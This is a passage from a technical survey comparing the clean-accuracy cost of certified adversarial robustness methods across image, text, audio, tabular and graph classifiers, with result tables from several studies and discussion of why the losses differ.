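| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

Melis and colleagues don't report a normally trained network, so the closest comparison is a network of the same seven-layer design that learned only from unaltered images, by copying a teacher's predictions. It reached 89.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and normal training would probably do at least as well. AD-CERT's accuracy is 10.7 points lower at 2/255, with 2.1 times as many errors, and 36.2 points lower at 8/255, with 4.6 times as many.

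At 8/255 the teacher's clean accuracy was 73.55%, so about 16 of the 36 points come from making the network resist attacks and the other 20 from making its robustness provable. On TinyImageNet, AD-CERT was 6.7 points less accurate than its teacher. On MNIST the gap was only 0.6 points, although each pixel could change by almost ten times as much as in the harder CIFAR-10 test.

The seven-layer design itself also lowers accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report 93.81% accuracy for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, about 4 points more than the substitute baseline.

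*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports randomized smoothing results for large pretrained classifiers that first use a diffusion model to remove the noise. The clean accuracies below count abstentions as errors, and the radii are Euclidean distances.

| Dataset and noise | Clean | Certified, radius 0.5 | Certified, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
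| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% |

The study gives no accuracy for the same classifiers without smoothing. Its own method uses a second smoothed network to set a noise level for each image, much as AdaptDel sets a deletion rate for each text. With further training, this method reached a clean accuracy of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.0% on ImageNet.

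### Losses across data types

Each pair of clean accuracies in the table below comes from a single study. A dash means the study gives no normally trained baseline. Negative numbers are gains.

| Task | Classes | Method | Normal, clean | Certified model, clean | Points lost | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | | | |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10 | Certified training | – | 79.2% | – | – |
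| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 10 | Certified training | – | 53.7% | – | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 200 | Certified training | – | 40.1% | – | – |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 1,000 | Smoothing | – | 74.4% | – | – |
| **Text** | | | | | | |
| IMDB, any number of synonyms | 2 | Certified training | 89% | 81% | 8 | 73% |
| SNLI, any number of synonyms | 3 | Certified training | 83% | 79% | 4 | 24% |
| AG News, two typos | 4 | Certified training | 89.5% | 87.6% | 1.9 | 18% |
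| SpamAssassin, 90% deleted | 2 | Smoothing | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.2 | 11% |
| IMDB, 90% deleted | 2 | Smoothing | 93.5% | 88.3% | 5.2 | 80% |
| Yelp, at least 90% deleted | 5 | Smoothing | 69.3% | 57.0% | 12.3 | 40% |
| SST-2, character edits | 2 | Lipschitz constraint | 87.2% | 66.6% | 20.6 | 161% |
| **Audio** | | | | | | |
| Spoken keywords, σ = 0.02 | 12 | Smoothing | – | at least 92.1% | – | – |
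| Speakers, σ = 0.2 | 40 | Noise, no certificates | 100% | 98.0% | 2.0 | from zero |
| **Tables** | | | | | | |
| Cod-rna, trees | 2 | Certified training | 96.6% | 93.1% | 3.5 | 103% |
| Diabetes, trees | 2 | Certified training | 77.3% | 72.7% | 4.6 | 20% |
| Diabetes, stumps | 2 | Smoothing | 74.7% | 79.9% | −5.2 | −21% |
| **Graphs** | | | | | | |
| Citeseer, word changes | 6 | Certified training | 67% | 68% | −1 | −3% |
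| PubMed, word changes | 3 | Certified training | 86% | 84% | 2 | 14% |
| Cora-ML, edge changes, GCN | 7 | Smoothing | 82.5% | 37.6% | 44.9 | 257% |
| Cora, edge changes, GPRGNN | 7 | Smoothing and adversarial training | 81.8% | 76.4% | 5.4 | 30% |

Accuracy losses vary as much within each type of data as between types. They range from 0.2 to 20.6 points for text, and from a small gain to a loss of 44.9 points for graphs. None of the image rows has a baseline from the same study, so the comparison with images relies on the estimates for AD-CERT. By these estimates, CIFAR-10 loses more points than most other tasks, but the difference is smaller when measured by the relative increase in error rate. For example, certified trees on cod-rna lose a third as many points as AD-CERT does at 2/255, but both roughly double the error rate.

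The table can't show which models get more protection for the accuracy they lose, because a limit of three typos and a limit of 8/255 per pixel have no common unit. Numerical and categorical changes are hard to compare even within a single row of tabular data. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) certifies a linear classifier on the Adult income data against both kinds of change together. With all categories fixed, some certificates covered numerical changes of up to 1.9 standard deviations. When the attacker could also change two categories, none covered more than 0.75. This gives a rough conversion between the two kinds of change, but only for that model and dataset.

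### The same method on images and other data

Studies that use one method on several types of data avoid some of these problems. In Chandrasekaran and colleagues' smoothing tests, for example, certified accuracy fell by similar proportions for speakers and road signs when the noise quadrupled. Lai, Zhu and colleagues also applied AuditVotes' confidence filter to CIFAR-10 and reported a 19.6% gain in certified accuracy, but the filter's certificates are unsound.

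*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. Its method, LeFCert, works with pretrained models that represent images or graph nodes in the same vector space as written descriptions. It assigns a new item to one of five classes, using ten labeled examples of each. The attacker replaces some of these examples and leaves the new item unchanged, unlike in most of the threats in the table.

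For each class, LeFCert sorts the distances between the new item and the ten examples, discards the four smallest and the four largest, and adds up the middle two. It then adds a term for the distance to the class's written description and predicts the class with the lowest total. An attacker who replaces three of a class's examples can make the class look more distant by turning the three smallest distances into very large ones, which moves the eighth and ninth smallest original distances into the middle. LeFCert certifies the prediction if the predicted class still has the lowest total after the worst such shifts in all classes. With five replaced examples, one of the attacker's values can reach the middle, and LeFCert certified no predictions.

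The table shows accuracy with and without the written descriptions. The certified columns allow for three replaced examples.

| Dataset | No descriptions, clean | No descriptions, certified | LeFCert, clean | LeFCert, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS (images) | 88% | 72% | 98% | 96% |
| Tiered-ImageNet (images) | 92% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| CUB200-2011 (bird images) | 96% | 66% | 96% | 84% |
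| Cora (graph) | 71% | 31% | 79% | 45% |
| CiteSeer (graph) | 53% | 19% | 65% | 49% |

The gap between clean and certified accuracy is 2 to 12 points for images and 16 to 34 points for graphs. Each image result comes from only 50 test images, so one image changes accuracy by 2 points. The gaps were also smaller for images (3 and 14 points) than for graphs (35 and 25 points) in a larger test with 500 items per dataset.

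In this study, images are easier to certify than graphs, probably because the image model separates the classes better, as its higher clean accuracy suggests. The study has no undefended baseline, so it doesn't measure how much clean accuracy the defense loses. The loss may be small, because discarding as many distances as possible gave the best results for both clean and certified accuracy.

### Are the permitted changes smaller outside images?

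Image researchers mostly test the same few perturbation sizes, such as 8/255, even though accuracy falls sharply at those sizes. The tree-model studies by Andriushchenko and Hein and by Gerlach and colleagues mostly allowed small perturbations, which makes their accuracy losses look smaller.

Perturbation sets without a common unit can be compared by how far they reduce an ordinary model's accuracy. The second column below shows the reduced accuracy. The IMDB and SNLI figures come from attacks, so the true values may be lower.

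| Task and permitted change | Ordinary model, worst case | Points lost in certified training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, any number of synonyms | 7.9% | 8 |
| SST, three typos | 10.3% | 5.6 |
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 19.0% | 0 |
| SNLI, any number of synonyms | 40.5% | 4 |
| Diabetes, 0.05 | 44.8% | 4.6 |
| Cod-rna, 0.025 | 58.4% | 3.5 |
| AG News, two typos | 65.1% | 1.9 |
| SST, three word swaps | 69.8% | 3.1 |

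Training against changes that do more damage to an ordinary model tends to lose more accuracy, except on the small breast cancer dataset. CIFAR-10 fits this pattern, since an attack at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of Yang and colleagues' normally trained network from 93.81% to zero. But this damage does not always predict the loss, because an ordinary model can be fragile for reasons that robust training easily removes. On the card fraud data, tiny changes defeated an ordinary forest, yet robust forests lost almost no accuracy.

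Robustness and accuracy need not conflict if the permitted changes are small enough that no altered image could belong to another class. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. In any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes, at least one pixel value differs by 0.212 or more, almost seven times the usual limit on changes to a pixel value of 8/255, or 0.031. The ratio is about 7 for MNIST, 3 for a dataset of house numbers (after removing three faulty examples) and 36 for a subset of ImageNet.

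They then prove that a perfect classifier exists for such data. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct. On CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on how far an attacker can move an image.

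This argument shows that the measured images don't force a loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show how to avoid one. Building the ideal classifier would require every image that could belong to each class, but in practice only a sample is available. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be closer to an example of another class than to any example of its own, even when the classes are well separated. Yang and colleagues also measure distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, so two images can be far apart by this measure and still look almost the same.

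The distance between classes does not predict robustness well on its own. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares three versions of MNIST with equal distances between classes and finds robust accuracies of 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6%. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), the theoretical minimum error under attack for MNIST and CIFAR-10 is lower than the error of the best defenses, which suggests that current methods cause much of the accuracy loss.

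Yang and colleagues found that overfitting causes part of the accuracy loss. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of its training images correctly but only 83.51% of new ones. On the house-number images, adding dropout to one robust training method raised its test accuracy from 92.39% to 95.19%, within 1.5 points of the best normal network. However, overfitting does not explain the accuracy loss in Jia and colleagues' certified review classifier.

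The distance between classes can't explain why text classifiers lose less accuracy than image classifiers. One edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so two classes can be a single edit apart. Relative to this distance, the changes permitted to text are larger than those permitted to images.

### Edge changes that alter the correct label

Graphs have a similar problem, but it is harder to see, because nobody can tell by looking at a citation graph whether a paper's topic still fits its links. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied artificial graphs for which they could calculate the correct answer. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Nodes of the same class are linked with probability 0.63% and nodes of different classes with probability 0.15%, which gives about as many links per node as in Cora. Each node has random numerical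 features, whose averages differ between the classes by K standard deviations.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues know how the graph is generated, so they can compute a node's most likely class before and after any change. They linked nodes to others of the opposite class and counted how often the most likely class changed.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Class changed by one edge | Class changed by three edges |
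|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

At K = 1, a model that withstands any three added edges would misclassify almost half of the altered nodes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call this over-robustness. In one of their tests at K = 0.5, it accounted for 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness. When the model also used the known labels of neighboring nodes, the share fell to 20.9% with no loss of test accuracy.

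Real graphs may behave similarly. On Cora-ML, a GCN typically kept its prediction for a paper with a single link even after an attack added more than ten links to papers on another topic. This is only indirect evidence, because nobody knows the correct labels of the altered papers and the attack was deliberately weak.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues also prove that robustness and accuracy don't conflict for a newly added node if robustness means changing the prediction when, and only when, the most likely class changes. The classifier that always picks the most likely class is then perfectly robust and has the highest possible accuracy. This result follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't guarantee that a GNN can learn this classifier.

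Current graph certificates instead count edges and require the same prediction whether or not the label should change. The simplest way to meet that requirement is to ignore the edges. The table shows that the best possible classifier would lose 23 points of accuracy by doing this at K = 1 but only half a point at K = 5. Adversarially trained GPRGNNs could almost ignore citations without losing much accuracy because the words in a paper already reveal much about its topic.

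### Redundancy in long inputs

When smoothing deletes 90% of the words, spam filters lose almost no accuracy, because the remaining words contain the same evidence, but classifiers of equally long movie reviews lose 5 points. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues also found that certified radii varied more from text to text with AdaptDel than with fixed deletion rates.

Redundancy also helps image classifiers. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues' smoothed classifiers were about equally accurate on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. At σ = 1.0, the ImageNet classifier was 8 points more accurate. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many pixels, so a denoiser can use many more neighboring values to reconstruct each object. The ImageNet classifier and denoiser are also larger, which probably explains part of the result.

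But the same radius allows less change per value in a larger image. If an attacker spreads a change of length 0.5 evenly, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can move by about 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with only a third of a step in an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels. Long recordings have the same disadvantage, as do long texts, where two edits affect a smaller share of the words.

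Redundancy therefore helps explain why some tasks lose less accuracy than others, but it isn't unique to text or audio. How a method removes information also matters. On images, *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) finds that hiding parts of the input gives higher certified accuracy but lower clean accuracy than adding noise. Text smoothing mostly hides or deletes words, so its small losses on some tasks don't come from a less damaging kind of alteration.

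### Shallow models and tight bounds

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from comparing certified training with adversarial training. Both make a model robust, but only certified training must also keep the bounds tight. The table shows the difference in clean accuracy between certified and adversarially trained models. For CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model is AD-CERT's teacher.

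| Model and task | Certified minus adversarial, clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −19.9 points |
| Seven-layer network, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −9.5 points |
| One convolutional layer, SST, three typos | −4.8 points |
| One convolutional layer, AG News, two typos | −2.9 points |
| Four-level trees, cod-rna | +4.0 points |

Accuracy falls most for deep networks, whose interval bounds are loose, and rises for trees, whose bounds are almost exact. The tasks and permitted input changes also differ, so depth may not explain the whole pattern. On MNIST, for example, the same seven-layer design loses only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

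Another advantage of discrete data is that a verifier can sometimes check every permitted variant of an input. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did this for word swaps, so they could get certificates for an adversarially trained text network without any certified training. Adversarially trained image networks are much harder to certify. Melis and colleagues could not verify any of the first ten images for any of their adversarially trained teacher networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

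According to Melis and colleagues, networks trained with tighter linear bounds consistently do worse than those trained with loose intervals, perhaps because the tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth. The best recent methods for images give the interval bound less weight in training rather than tightening it. On TinyImageNet, reducing this weight in AD-CERT raised clean accuracy. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but collapsed as the weight fell further. The text studies with interval training did not use such methods, which might also reduce the accuracy lost in text models.

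Even shallow models can lose a lot of accuracy. LipsLev's networks, which have a single convolutional layer, lost more than 20 points. The Lipschitz approach does better on images when the permitted changes are large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the Lipschitz-constrained network SortNet reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. At 2/255, its clean accuracy was 11 points lower than AD-CERT's.

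Small accuracy losses for shallow models can also be misleading, because they are measured against a baseline that is also shallow. Replacing BERT with a certified convolutional network would lower accuracy on movie reviews by at least 11 points, about the same as the estimated loss for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Pretrained base classifiers

Pretraining can't explain the small accuracy losses from certified training, since the text networks, trees and GCNs in those studies are mostly small models trained from scratch. Pretraining might explain why smoothed text classifiers do well, because most of them use BERT or RoBERTa. But the smoothed image classifiers in Sun and colleagues' tests are also large pretrained models, and on CIFAR-10 their accuracy still fell to 48% with the strongest noise.

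In one version of LeFCert, Lai, Xue and colleagues added Gaussian noise of σ = 1.0 to 1,000 copies of each labeled image and averaged the vectors that a strong pretrained model produced for them. They did this to limit how much a small change to the image can affect its vector. In a second version, a diffusion model removed the noise before the pretrained model processed the copies.

| Dataset | LeFCert, clean | With noise | With noise and denoiser |
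|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-FS | 98% | 76% | 68% |
| Tiered-ImageNet | 98% | 84% | 96% |
| CUB200-2011 | 96% | 80% | 90% |

Noise lowered accuracy by 14 to 22 points, although the versions with noise also measure distances differently. The denoiser recovered most of the loss on the two datasets with large images but made results worse on CIFAR-FS, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Lai, Xue and colleagues had to train their own diffusion model for CIFAR-FS but used an existing one for the other two datasets, so either the image size or the quality of the denoiser could explain the worse results.

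Training on the noise seems to matter more than pretraining in general. Further training on noisy images raised the clean accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method on ImageNet from 67.8% to 74.0%. Training on altered inputs also removed most of the extra errors that noise caused in DeepSpeech2's transcripts. Such training probably partly explains why smoothed RoBERTa did better than the larger Vicuna.

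### Fewer classes and easier tasks

Many of the text and tabular tasks have only two classes, while the image datasets have 10 to 1,000. But the number of classes is a poor guide to how much accuracy is lost. Smoothing with the same deletion rate loses 0.2 points on spam detection and 5.2 on movie reviews, which both have two classes. AD-CERT loses less than a point on MNIST and up to 36 on CIFAR-10, which both have ten.

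An ordinary model's accuracy on the task is a better guide to the loss. Digit recognition, spam detection and identifying one of 40 speakers all have baselines of 98% or more and lose at most about 2 points. When the baseline is this high, the inputs usually contain clear evidence for each class, so losing some of it changes few predictions. Cod-rna is an exception, with a baseline of 96.6% and a loss of 3.5 points.

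Models also have less accuracy to lose on tasks with few classes, because guessing gets many answers right. On movie reviews, guessing is right half the time, so a fall from 89% to 81% removes 8 of the 39 points above guessing, or about 21%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the estimated loss is 10.7 of about 80 points above guessing, or 13%, and at 8/255 it is 45%. AdaptDel loses 25% of its points above guessing on Yelp if the five classes are equally common. By this measure, interval training on reviews and smoothing on Yelp lose more accuracy than certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.
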